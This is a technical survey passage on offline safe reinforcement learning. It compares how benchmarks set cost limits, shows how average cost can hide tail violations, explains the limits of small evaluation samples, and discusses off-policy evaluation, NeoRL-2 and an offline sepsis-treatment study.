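LSPC allows a clean comparison of cost limits because it doesn't use the limit in training. In its own paper, it passed all 28 tasks under DSRL's three limits. In the FOCAL paper, it was tested on 26 of those tasks and passed 15.

| Suite | Score averaged over three limits | Episodic cost this implies | Score at a limit of 5 or 10 | Episodic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
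| MetaDrive | 0.29 | 5.0 | 1.22 | 6.1 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.20 | 3.4 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.27 | 9.3 | 1.29 | 12.9 |

On the driving tasks, the two groups measured nearly the same behaviour, about five or six unsafe steps per trip, but one group's table lists it as comfortably safe and the other's as unsafe. The highest cost LSPC incurred in the FOCAL paper was about 34 on Safety-Gymnasium and 10 elsewhere, so the same policies would have passed all 26 tasks under DSRL's protocol, though the worst would have passed only narrowly.

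The limit also changes the order of the methods. The next table counts passes on the eight Bullet tasks.

| Method | DSRL, three limits | O3SRL paper, limit 5 | FOCAL paper, limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 6 | 1 | Not tested |
| CDT | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| CPQ | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FISOR | Not tested | 6 | 8 |

BC-Safe is at the top of the first column but tied for last in the second. Five of its seven failures at a limit of 5 had costs between 5.8 and 8.1, so those policies would have passed at a limit of 10. The tighter limit also leaves BC-Safe with less training data. If CarCircle's costs are evenly spread, as assumed earlier, about 580 trajectories fall within a limit of 40 and only about 70 within a limit of 5.

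Of the four methods tested under both cost-limit settings, only CPQ is safe on more tasks in the O3SRL paper, gaining one. CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as costly, which suits a limit that allows almost no cost, but its return was 0.03 or less on three of the five tasks where it was safe.

Small limits therefore favor methods that minimize cost whatever the limit, such as FISOR, and large limits favor methods that use the cost they are allowed. Settings can bias the comparison further. O3SRL's rule for spacing λ uses a reference limit of 5, the same limit as in its main test. Most of the methods it was compared with ran on DSRL's code, and if they kept the default settings, they used values tuned at a limit of 40.

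### When the tables still disagree

Safety verdicts can differ between papers even when they use the same cost limit. The O3SRL and FOCAL papers both test CDT, CPQ, COptiDICE and FISOR on the eight Bullet tasks at a limit of 5, which gives 32 pairs of results. In seven pairs, the policy is safe in one paper and unsafe in the other. CPQ's normalized cost on CarRun is 0.20 in one paper and 10.49 in the other. FISOR is unsafe on BallRun and DroneRun in the O3SRL paper, with normalized costs of 1.28 and 2.52, but safe on both in the FOCAL paper, with 0.00 and 0.55.

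BC-All helps show how much of this comes from the experiments rather than the limits. It never uses the limit, so its episodic cost on a given dataset should be much the same in every paper. On AntVelocity the costs are similar, about 128 in DSRL's results and 122 in FOCAL's. But on HalfCheetahVelocity the cost is about 449 in DSRL's results, 179 in FOCAL's and 106 in the certified curation paper. On medium roads with sparse traffic, it is 57 in DSRL's and 9 in FOCAL's. The DSRL figures are converted from averaged scores. Gaps this large in the simplest baseline must come from training settings, chance or the simulator, which also affect every other row of the same tables.

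To compare papers, a reader therefore needs to convert normalized costs back to episodic costs by multiplying them by the cost limit. In the O3SRL experiments, a learner that ignored cost on DroneCircle scored 18.18, 4.54 and 2.27 at limits of 5, 20 and 40, which all correspond to an episodic cost of about 91. The conversion is exact when a paper uses one limit. When a paper averages scores over three limits, the conversion works only for methods that ignore the limit, because other methods have a different episodic cost at each one.

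### Zero or a budget

The best argument for a positive cost limit is that some costs measure the use of a resource the task requires. The crop-spraying drone, for example, can't spray without using its battery.

A cost limit of zero may also be impossible to meet, because a robot may start in a state from which every policy breaks the rule. In such states, FISOR itself only tries to limit the harm. Stricter limits also lower return. Raising O3SRL's limit from 5 to 40 raised its return from 0.62 to 0.76 on BallCircle and from 0.32 to 0.38 on DroneRun. In the FOCAL paper, FISOR's return is about 0 on both CarButton tasks and on SwimmerVelocity.

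DSRL's cost limits, however, don't represent how much harm anyone would accept. They are round numbers applied to tasks of very different lengths, and a hospital could not use them to work out how many adverse events a treatment policy would cause. A limit on total cost also makes violations interchangeable, so a car can crash and still stay within the limit by speeding less.

The two positions mostly concern different kinds of cost, and the general form of the problem already allows a separate limit for each kind. A driving policy could have a limit of zero on collisions and a positive limit on speeding. DSRL's driving data can't be used this way in their current form because they have only a single cost per step.

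A cost limit of zero is hard to test. A policy that violates the limit in one episode out of twenty has about a 5% chance of completing 60 test episodes without a violation, which would give it a perfect score.

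## Average cost and the worst episodes

A policy that incurs no cost in 90 of its 100 test episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten has an average cost of 10. It therefore meets a limit of 25, although one episode in ten costs four times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use this example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* to argue that researchers should score the worst episodes as well as the average.

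### Violation rate and CVaR

The violation rate is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the limit, 10% in the example. CVaR at 10%, short for conditional value at risk, is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. With 100 test episodes sorted by cost, from C₁ up to C₁₀₀, it is

CVaR = (C₉₁ + C₉₂ + … + C₁₀₀) / 10

which comes to 100 here. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR at 10% is within the limit.

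The four policies below all have an average cost of 10, and the limit is 25.

| Cost per episode | Average | CVaR at 10% | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 every time | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 30 in a third of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| 100 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 1% |

The usual rule for the multiplier λ responds only to the gap between the average cost and the limit, so it treats all four policies alike. The violation rate makes the last policy look nearly as safe as the first, because it counts a cost of 26 and a cost of 1,000 as one violation each. CVaR at 10% gives the last two policies the same score, because it averages each of the last policy's catastrophic episodes with nine clean ones. Averaging over only the worst 1% gives them different scores, 100 and 1,000, but takes far more test episodes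 to estimate.

If more than 10% of episodes exceed the limit, the average cost of the worst 10% exceeds it too, so a tail-safe policy has a violation rate of at most 10%. Because costs can't be negative, the total cost of the worst 10% of episodes can't exceed the total for all episodes, so CVaR at 10% is at most ten times the average cost. A normalized cost of 0.1 or less at a single limit is therefore enough to show that the test episodes were tail-safe. A normalized cost between 0.1 and 1 passes the benchmark but doesn't show whether they were.

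### Worst episodes of policies trained online

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail of the cost distribution for five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and 1,000 steps per episode. The policies all learned by trial and error in the simulator, where the cost of each episode could be measured, rather than from logged data. After training, each policy ran for 100 episodes, each with a new random layout. Only PointGoal1 has results for all five algorithms.

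| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | CVaR at 10% | CVaR / limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a multiplier | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |

On PointGoal2 and PointButton1, the tail costs were 9.8 to 18.2 times the limit.

CPO's policies had an average cost of 19, which is within the limit, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. Those episodes account for about 73% of the total cost, and the rest averaged about 6. The other eight combinations of algorithm and task had average costs of 47 to 87, so they would have failed even the ordinary test on the mean.

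A second experiment has two more cases like CPO's, both on PointPush1. SAC with a multiplier had an average cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76, and OQ-SAC had an average cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204. The worst tenth of OQ-SAC's episodes must have produced practically all the cost, since 204 is as high as CVaR can go with an average of about 20. Both methods had a return of about zero. So in these experiments, the navigation policies that passed on average and failed in the tail also did little or none of the task.

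A policy can rarely exceed the cost limit and still have a high CVaR. In a test with two hazards in PointGoal1, an OQ-SAC policy stayed within the limit in 94 of 100 episodes, but its CVaR was 116. The worst ten episodes therefore cost about 1,162 in total. Four of them were within the limit and cost at most 100 together, so the six violations averaged at least 177, about seven times the limit. This was a single training run, but the same lower bound applies to any policy with that violation rate and CVaR.

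### Tightening the constraint

If training on the average cost still leaves some episodes with very high cost, the obvious response is to train on a stricter criterion. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches in 38 runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1.

- The first learns which states lead to a violation, much as FISOR does, and ignores reward in them.
- The second gives the policy the unspent share of its budget as an input and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out.
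- The third raises λ according to the tail of the last ten training episodes. For CVaR at 10%, that tail is just the single worst episode.
- The fourth replaces the cost critic's single estimate with 32 quantiles of future cost and penalizes the highest ones.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty grew, return fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. Each configuration had only one training run, so the individual numbers are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 38 runs failed.

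OQ-SAC penalizes the upper quantiles of predicted cost and explores optimistically. On four locomotion tasks from the Velocity group, it was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run had a CVaR of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC had a return of 2,868 with zero cost, while SAC with a multiplier had an average cost of 308 and a CVaR of 597.

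Special handling of the tail was unnecessary on at least two of these tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper. A version of OQ-SAC that penalized average predicted cost was also tail-safe on both, with slightly higher returns than the full version. The HalfCheetah comparison is uneven because the full version trained for half as long. The simplest remedy is to train for a lower average cost than the real limit. Ordinary SAC with a multiplier became tail-safe on both tasks when the researchers lowered its training target from 25 to 10 or 5, although they tried this with only one seed.

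Tetteh and Fleming explain the difference by how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and high in return. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's test episodes stayed within the limit and had high returns. On PointButton1 only 7% of its episodes were safe, and on PointGoal2 the safe ones had returns near zero. The safety half of this explanation is partly true by definition, since a policy with more than 10% unsafe episodes can't be tail-safe. It is more informative that safe episodes on navigation tasks so often had returns near zero. That fits a task in which the hazards lie between the robot and its goal, though the researchers say their results don't isolate the cause.

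### What carries over to offline policies

Both measures apply to any policy that someone can run, however it was trained. The multiplier's weakness also applies to BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, which use the same kind of rule. The tail costs don't transfer to offline methods, and they may be too pessimistic for some of them.

The best offline evidence is in the appendices of *Certified Safety Curation*, whose policies imitate trajectories selected for safety. Haroon and Fleming trained five policies per task, ran each for 100 episodes, and counted the episodes over the limit. From that count, they used the exact binomial method to calculate an upper bound on the true violation rate with 90% confidence. The bound is the highest rate at which a count as low as the observed one would still occur 10% of the time. The last three columns below show these bounds, which are somewhat higher than the observed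 rates.

| Task | Cost limit | Curated policy, average cost | Copying everything | BC-Safe | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 20 | 1 | 100% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| HopperVelocity | 20 | 3 | 96.1% | 24.6% | 4.5% |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 7.9 | 40.8% | 14.7% | 11.7% |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 8.7 | 63.7% | 22.1% | 17.5% |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 20.8 | 86.0% | 35.0% | 31.8% |
| CarButton2 | 25 | 19.1 | 42.8% | 26.0% | 24.8% |
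| PointCircle1 | 25 | 17.5 | 99.9% | 8.5% | 28.9% |

Pooled over all fifteen tasks, the upper bound on the share of episodes that exceed the cost limit is 62.7% for copying everything, 24.3% for BC-Safe and 22.4% for curation. The BC-Safe figure is more surprising because its training data contain no trajectory over the limit.

A policy can pass the benchmark's test and still violate its limit regularly. On CarGoal1, copying everything gave an average cost of 22.4, which is within the limit, but about a third of the test episodes exceeded it. The curated policies on PointGoal2 passed too, and about 29% of their episodes were over the limit. (Both rates come from working back from the printed upper limits.)

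Haroon and Fleming don't report CVaR, but their figures are enough to apply Tetteh and Fleming's test, which a method passes only if all of its training runs are tail-safe. The curated policies meet the average cost limit on four Velocity tasks and eight navigation tasks. On each navigation task, the violation rate across the five policies was about 10% or more, so at least one policy must have exceeded the limit in ten or more of its 100 episodes. The average cost of that policy's ten worst episodes was therefore over the limit, so curation fails the test on all eight navigation tasks.

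On AntVelocity, none of the 500 episodes exceeded the limit, so all five policies pass. The other three Velocity tasks had violation rates below 5%, which is compatible with passing but doesn't prove it. This is the same split between locomotion and navigation that Tetteh and Fleming found in the online setting.

The offline policies probably have milder tails than the online ones, however. A CVaR can't exceed ten times the average cost, so for the curated policies it was at most 87 on PointGoal1, 208 on PointGoal2 and 143 on PointButton1. The lowest values among the standard online algorithms were 110, 297 and 242. Some of the difference comes from caution, because the curated policies' return on PointGoal1 was 7.2, against about 25 for the best online ones. But on PointGoal2 their return was 6.2, similar to the 5.5 and 7.9 of the two online algorithms that made any progress. If the two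 papers used the same version of the tasks, the CVaR of 130 that no amount of tightening could get below on PointGoal1 was a limit of those learners, not of the task.

### A repeat with 2,000 episodes

Haroon and Fleming then ran every curated policy for 2,000 new episodes without retraining it. Average cost stayed on the same side of the limit in all fifteen tasks, and was within it in twelve. The averages changed slightly, for example from 8.7 to 9.4 on PointGoal1 and from 20.8 to 18.5 on PointGoal2. For policies like these, 500 episodes spread over five training runs are evidently enough to tell whether average cost is within the limit.

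The larger run also made it possible to compute an upper bound on each policy's true average cost. The bound adds two margins to the observed average, one for the spread of the costs and one for the largest possible cost of an episode, 1,000. With 2,000 episodes the second margin is about 3.5. With 100 it would be about 71, nearly three times the cost limit, so even a policy with zero cost in every test episode would exceed the limit. The upper bound was within the limit for all five policies on ten of the fifteen tasks. CarButton2 missed by 1.1, although each of its policies had an observed average within the limit.

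PointCircle1 failed for a different reason. Its average cost over the five policies was 21.0, which passes under the benchmark's rule, but two of them averaged 59.1 and 27.6, while the other three averaged between 4.7 and 7.3. An average over training seeds can therefore hide an unsafe policy, just as an average over episodes can hide an unsafe episode. Someone who trains a single policy has no other seeds to compare it with, and Haroon and Fleming found that the size and purity of the selected data were only weakly related to a policy's cost.

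Of the fifteen policies that failed, eight were over the limit even in their median episode, so rare disasters were not the main problem, and the average cost would have been enough to detect these eight failures. The tail measures matter most for the policies that pass.

### What 60 episodes can show

If a method has no violations in any of the 60 episodes that DSRL's protocol runs at each cost limit, its true violation rate p could still be as high as the solution of

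(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

which is about 4.9%, at 95% confidence. The 60 episodes come from three separately trained policies, and anyone who deploys one of them has only 20 episodes of evidence about it.

| Episodes, none over the limit | Highest violation rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy violates its limit in fewer than 1% of episodes takes 299 episodes without a violation. Sixty episodes without a violation can't rule out a violation rate of 4.9%, which would mean about five violations a day for a delivery robot that makes a hundred trips daily.

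Most papers don't report how many of the 60 episodes exceeded the limit. A normalized cost of 0.3 at a limit of 10 means that the 60 episodes had a total cost of 180. Every episode could have had a cost of 3, or one could have had a cost of 180 and the other 59 a cost of zero. The first policy would have no violations and a CVaR, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, of 3. The second would have one violation, at eighteen times the limit, and a CVaR of 30. The test program already has the cost of each episode, so reporting the number of violations and the CVaR would take only a few lines of code, although the CVaR would be an average of only six episodes.

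A small sample can also put the measured average on the wrong side of the cost limit. Suppose a policy incurs no cost in 97% of episodes, but in the other 3% it gets stuck in a hazard and incurs a cost of 1,000. Its true average cost is 30, over a limit of 25. With one bad episode among the 60, the measured average is 16.7, and with two it is 33.3. The policy therefore passes if it has at most one bad episode, which happens about 46% of the time. The repeat with 2,000 episodes suggests that the curated policies do not behave this way. It is weaker evidence that this holds for policies such as BCQ-Lag's on HalfCheetahVelocity, whose costs were higher than any in the data.

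### Limiting the tail during training

Several methods put the tail into the training objective, but the clearest examples learn online. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2023) comes closest to the offline setting. Its method limits CVaR while reusing old experience from a buffer. It adjusts its estimates for distribution shift and keeps each new policy close to the contents of the buffer, much as offline learners stay close to a log. Kim and Oh report that the method met its constraints within few steps in simulation and real-world tests. Unlike an offline log, however, the buffer keeps filling with episodes from the current policy, so errors in the tail estimate show up in new data.

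Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the violation rate to a chosen ε. Counting violations directly works badly when ε is small. At 1%, a batch of 100 training episodes contains about one violation, which gives the learner almost nothing to improve on. They instead use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the violation rate of any cost distribution from its mean μ and standard deviation σ. The policy has to satisfy

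(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (κ − μ)²

with μ no higher than the limit κ. For ε = 10% and κ = 25, a policy with an average cost of 10 needs a standard deviation of at most 5. The policy in the opening example has a standard deviation of 30, so it fails. This is stricter than necessary, because the inequality allows for the worst possible distribution. For that same policy it gives a bound of 80% on the violation rate, which is really 10%. Tangri and Calliess report that theirs was the only method to meet the constraint reliably in all three of their test environments.

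In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) compare the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour, without modelling the tail. Their method switches from improving return to reducing cost whenever the two differ too much. The comparison treats every cost over the limit the same, so the method controls how often violations happen more directly than how severe they are. They report that it had fewer and less severe violations during training than the methods they compared it with.

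None of OSRL's seven offline methods limits CVaR or the violation rate. Most of the later methods tested on DSRL also limit the average, including O3SRL, which Chemingui and colleagues scored only on average cost. DRCORL adds a margin to its estimated cost based on how much its critics disagree about the average, so the margin is not a tail constraint. If five critics all estimated an average of 10 for the policy in the opening example, the margin would be zero. FISOR aims for no violations in any state, which is stricter than any tail constraint, but its researchers also scored it on average cost.

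Filtering the data is the closest thing to an offline limit on the violation rate. But BC-Safe filters more strictly than certified curation, and its pooled upper limit was still slightly higher.

Tangri and Calliess's constraint looks the easiest to adapt, because a critic could learn both of its ingredients from logged steps. The mean is what an ordinary cost critic estimates. For the standard deviation, the learner also needs the average of the squared episodic cost, which splits into a sum over steps:

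C(τ)² = Σ (cₜ² + 2 yₜ cₜ)

Here cₜ is the cost at step t and yₜ is the total cost before step t. A program can compute both from the log. A second critic could then estimate this sum if it receives yₜ as an input, much as CCAC's critics receive the remaining budget.

However, the errors would matter more than they do for the average. At ε = 10%, the constraint multiplies the estimated variance by nine, and that estimate depends most on long runs of violations, the episodes where the new policy is most likely to have moved outside the data. DSRL would also be poorly suited to developing such a method, because its density filter distorts how often bad episodes occur.

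## Logged data from real systems, where no simulator can check the policy

Nearly every score so far, including the bounds on violation rates, comes from running the finished policy and measuring the results. A hospital that trains a treatment policy on its own records can't do that without using the policy on patients. For the same reason, it can't choose its training settings through test runs, which the benchmark's baselines depended on.

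### How the baselines got their settings

Liu and colleagues tuned OSRL's methods in three steps, judging the results each time by running the trained policies in the simulator.

1. They removed the cost limit and adjusted general settings, such as the learning rate and the size of the networks, until the learner could do the task. They started from the defaults of Tianshou, a reinforcement learning library, and most learners needed only a few trials.
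2. They set the cost limit to 40 and searched a grid of safety settings, such as the size of the cost penalty, for the combination with the best overall performance.
3. They searched a second grid of settings that only one method has, such as the number of attention heads in CDT.

They say they wanted to show the best each method can achieve, and they leave tuning without a simulator to other research. That is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, since a poor tuning rule could make a good method look bad. It is also normal practice. According to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), most offline papers report results for the best settings.

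A user who has only logged data needs to know how well a method performs when its hyperparameters are chosen without testing the policy. That performance can be much worse than with tuned hyperparameters. The experiments in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) confirm that offline methods are sensitive to these choices. O3SRL also became unsafe on DroneRun when its developers changed how often it updated λ.

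Tuning hyperparameters on the real system would defeat the purpose of offline learning. For example, a grid of five penalty sizes and four learning rates gives 20 policies. Testing each policy for 20 episodes would take 400 episodes on the real system, many of them run by policies with bad settings.

### Estimating cost from the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's cost from the log, without a simulator. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) explains why this is harder than checking an ordinary classifier. A classifier's error rate can be measured by running it on stored examples. A driving log shows what happened after the old driver's actions, but the new policy would have acted differently.

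One approach, importance weighting, gives each logged trajectory a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a 100-step trajectory, that trajectory gets a weight of about 83 million, so a few trajectories can determine the estimate.

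Le and colleagues propose fitted Q evaluation instead. To estimate the cost of a policy π, it works as follows.

1. Start with a network Q that takes a state and an action and outputs a random guess at the future cost.
2. For every logged step, compute the target y = c + γ Q(s′, π(s′)), where c is the recorded cost, s′ is the recorded next state and π(s′) is the action the new policy would take there.
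3. Train a new network to predict y from the logged state and action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, using the latest network for the targets.
5. Average Q(s, π(s)) over the starting states.

Suppose a car approaches a bend and then takes it, and γ is 0.9. In the log, some drivers took the bend at 40 km/h, at a cost of 0, and others took it at 60 km/h, at a cost of 2. The policy under evaluation takes it at 60 km/h. If the initial estimates are all zero, the first round gives a cost of 2 for the bend and 0 for the approach. The second round gives the approach a cost of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is correct. On a longer road, each further round would carry costs back one more step.

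Now suppose the policy takes the bend at 90 km/h, which no logged driver did. A straight line through the costs at the two recorded speeds predicts a cost of 5, so the estimate for the approach is 4.5. If a car at that speed leaves the road and incurs a cost of 50, the true figure is 45. The method cannot detect the error because the log has no trip at that speed.

The check uses the same kind of target as BCQ-Lag's cost critic, so it shares a weakness with the method it is checking. But the policy stays fixed during the evaluation, so it can't drift towards actions whose cost the network underestimates.

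Le and colleagues also use fitted Q evaluation inside training. In each round, their algorithm trains a policy for the current penalty on cost, estimates that policy's performance and cost, and adjusts the penalty according to the gap between the estimated cost and the limit. It stops when, by these estimates, little improvement is left. The result is a mixture of all the trained policies, and running it means picking one at random. An equal mixture of a policy with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 40 has an average cost of 20, so it meets a limit of 20 even though the second policy's cost is twice the limit.

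"Batch Policy Learning under Constraints" tested its algorithm on a small navigation task and on a simulated racing car that had to keep to its lane and drive smoothly. The paper reports that fitted Q evaluation was more accurate than other popular estimators, especially on the car.

### Choosing a policy without running it

In principle, off-policy evaluation could replace the simulator in all three tuning steps. The user would estimate the return and cost of each candidate policy, discard those whose estimated cost exceeds the limit, and keep the one with the highest estimated return.

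But fitted Q evaluation has its own settings to tune, such as the network design, as *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) adds that this second tuning problem is not obviously easier than the first.

Choosing among many candidates also favours policies whose costs happen to be underestimated. Suppose ten policies all have a true cost of 25, the limit is 20, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. Each policy has about a 16% chance of appearing safe, and there is about an 82% chance that at least one does, in which case the user would deploy an unsafe policy.

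Experiments on offline policy selection have had mixed results. The 2020 study of hyperparameter selection identified a strategy that worked well on several difficult tasks, and found that policies trained to stay close to the behaviour policy are easier to evaluate and rank. In *NeoRL* (2021), a benchmark built around cautious, limited data, Qin, Zhang and colleagues found that choosing policies by off-policy evaluation was hardly better than choosing at random. They recommend keeping a separate test log for the evaluation.

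Both studies concern return, where the estimates only have to rank the policies correctly. Cost estimates have to be close to the true values, so offline selection for safety is probably harder than these results suggest.

Researchers could use DSRL to measure how much harder it is to check a policy without a simulator, because each of its tasks has both a log and a simulator. They could run fitted Q evaluation on every policy in the OSRL comparison and plot estimated cost against measured cost. If policies close to the data were the easiest to check, as in the 2020 study, the policies a cautious warehouse operator could trust would be the ones that improve least on what it already does.

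### NeoRL-2: can a method beat the controller already in use?

The operator's own question is whether a new policy would do better than the present controller, and Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *NeoRL-2*, built a benchmark around it. Drawing on their experience of applying offline learning in industry, they chose five features that earlier benchmarks underrepresent:

- delays between an action and its effect
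- outside influences such as wind
- safety constraints that the logged controller always respected
- data from traditional controllers
- very small datasets.

In the pipeline task, the policy controls a water gate at one end of a 100-metre pipe and has to produce a target flow at the other end. The flow there responds to the gate after a delay, and the target changes about three times in a run.

The data are much narrower than DSRL's, which come from a mix of experts at many cost limits. For most tasks, Gao and colleagues trained a learner in the simulator and collected data with saved versions that ranked in the 20–75% range by performance. For a task with two masses joined by springs, they used a PID controller instead. None of the controllers varied its actions at random, so each log contains almost no evidence about the effects of other actions. Most training sets have 100,000 steps,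 but the nuclear fusion task has only 2,000.

They tested nine methods, scoring a random policy as 0 and a good policy trained online as 100.

| Task | Main difficulty | Logged controller | Best method | Methods above the log, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Delay | 69 | TD3BC, 82 | 3 |
| Blood glucose | Delay, random meals | 74 | BC, 75 | 2 |
| Rocket landing | Wind, little data | 75 | TD3BC, 80 | 2 |
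| Hopping robot | Random friction | 29 | MOBILE, 35 | 8 |
| Masses and springs | PID data | 57 | EDAC, 79 | 9 |
| Nuclear fusion | Little data | 49 | RAMBO, 60 | 7 |
| Running robot with safety limits | No violations allowed, little data | 74 | CQL, 71 | 0 |

TD3BC, which maximizes estimated return minus a penalty for departing from the logged actions, beat the log on six of the seven tasks, but its average lead across all seven was only about 3 points. No method beat the log by 5 points on more than three tasks. The four methods that learn a model of the system from the log (MOPO, COMBO, RAMBO and MOBILE) were mostly less stable.

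Even a method that leads by several points may not have learned what works. Behaviour cloning ignores reward, yet it scored 8 points above the log on the masses and springs and 6 points above on fusion. A PID controller acts partly on past errors, so a network that imitates it from the present state alone may become a slightly different controller that happens to do better.

*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a later method, ACPO, that scored best on four of the seven datasets and had a much higher total score than TD3BC.

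The running robot is the task closest to offline safe learning. Breaking its safety limits ends the episode with a large negative score, and no method matched the logged controller. RAMBO scored −422, far worse than random actions. Four of OSRL's seven methods stayed within the cost limit on DSRL's HalfCheetahVelocity task, which uses a similar robot. But that dataset includes trajectories both within and above the limit, and the limit allows 20 to 80 unsafe steps per episode.

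NeoRL-2 therefore tests whether a method can improve on one careful controller using data that contain no violations, but it has no separate measure of safety. According to the *Dataset Card for NeoRL-2* from Polixir, the company that built the benchmark, the data have columns for rewards and terminations but none for costs, and none of the nine methods takes a cost limit. When behaviour cloning scores 3 points below the log on the running robot, the score doesn't show whether the cloned policy ran more slowly or sometimes broke the rule.

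NeoRL-2 has the same tuning problem as DSRL. Gao and colleagues judged offline evaluation too unreliable, so they ran the policies in the simulators and reported results for each method's best settings. Someone with only the logs should expect a smaller lead over the current controller, or none. Gao and colleagues couldn't use real business data because of privacy and because nobody could have tested the policies on the real systems. The fusion simulator comes closest to real data, since it is a neural network trained on records from a real device.

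### Treating sepsis within past practice

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, a public hospital database. All the patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The records cover up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, divided into four-hour windows. In each window, the policy receives 13 numbers, such as oxygen saturation, urine output and age, and chooses a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

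The reward is higher when a standard organ failure score is lower. The two safety constraints are oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, and each has its own limit.

Their method, OGSRL, has three parts.

1. A patient model predicts what happens after a treatment by finding similar past cases in the records.
2. A "guardian" estimates how common each combination of patient state and treatment is in the records, and marks rare combinations as outside the data.
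3. CPO, one of the online algorithms in FSRL, trains a policy on simulated patients. It has to meet the two medical constraints and a third one that limits how often treatment goes outside the data.

The third constraint applies to states as well as treatments. Even when each dose is ordinary, a series of them can bring a patient into a condition that the records barely cover, where the model's predictions are poor.

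Yan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that meets the third constraint keeps patients within the data for a chosen number of steps H. If the medical limits used in training are stricter than the real ones by at least the model's error, the policy is also safe for real patients, with a probability of at least

1 − 2β − 4δ

where β is the accepted risk of leaving the data and δ is the accepted risk that the estimates fail. With both at 5%, the guarantee holds with a probability of 70%.

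The required margin is a bigger problem. It includes the term

γ^(H+1) (2 − γ) c_max / (1 − γ)²

for whatever happens after step H, where c_max is the largest cost of one step. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, and H = 20, this comes to about 8,200 c_max, while the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 c_max. No limit can be tightened by that much. Shrinking the term to a single c_max would require patients to stay within the data for more than 900 steps, or about five months. A γ of 0.8 would make the term small, but then a violation one day later would count only about a quarter as much as one now.

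The experiments also replace parts of the system that the proof covers, including the guardian, with approximations that are easier to compute, so the evidence for the tested policy has to come from its evaluation.

That evaluation starts from the real condition of a patient in the test set. The policy chooses a treatment and the patient model predicts the next state, repeating until the period ends or the model predicts death. Yan and colleagues estimate a mortality of 1.38% for their policy, against 6.32% for standard care. The table shows the estimates alongside the share of decisions on which each policy roughly agreed with the clinicians. CQL is a standard offline learner that lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, CCQL is a variant of CQL, and TRPO ignores the medical constraints.

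| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| CPO with guardian | 54.9% | 1.38% |
| TRPO with guardian | 57.1% | 2.32% |
| CQL | 78.9% | 4.86% |
| CCQL | 82.7% | 4.81% |
| CCQL with guardian | 82.7% | 5.17% |
| CQL with guardian | 90.9% | 5.53% |
| Standard care | | 6.32% |

Estimated mortality falls almost steadily as the policies move away from what clinicians did. Clinicians may have had a lot of room to improve, but the policies that differ most from their decisions are also the hardest to evaluate, so the largest estimated benefits are the least trustworthy. The two policies at the top of the table also trained on the same kind of patient model that scored them. If the model wrongly predicts that a certain dose helps, training steers the policy towards that dose, and the evaluation then counts the error as a reduction in mortality.

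The guardian does prevent gross failures. Without it, the CPO policy agreed with clinicians on 0.004% of decisions and changed fluid doses between windows by about 76 times as much as clinicians did. Its simulated patients became too unstable for a mortality estimate. Yet this policy had the best score for escalating treatment when oxygen or urine output was low, at 49.6%, so a high score is weak evidence that a treatment is sensible.

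The guardian can't correct for information missing from the records. Suppose doctors give a high dose mainly to patients who look strong enough to tolerate it, and the 13 numbers don't capture how strong a patient looks. High doses will then appear to work well for everyone with the same numbers, so the policy will also give them to frail patients, and the guardian will treat those doses as familiar.

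OGSRL tests learning from real human decisions and keeping medical limits separate, neither of which DSRL tests. However, it does not measure what the policy does when executed, so its results cannot support the kind of violation bound that executed episodes provide.

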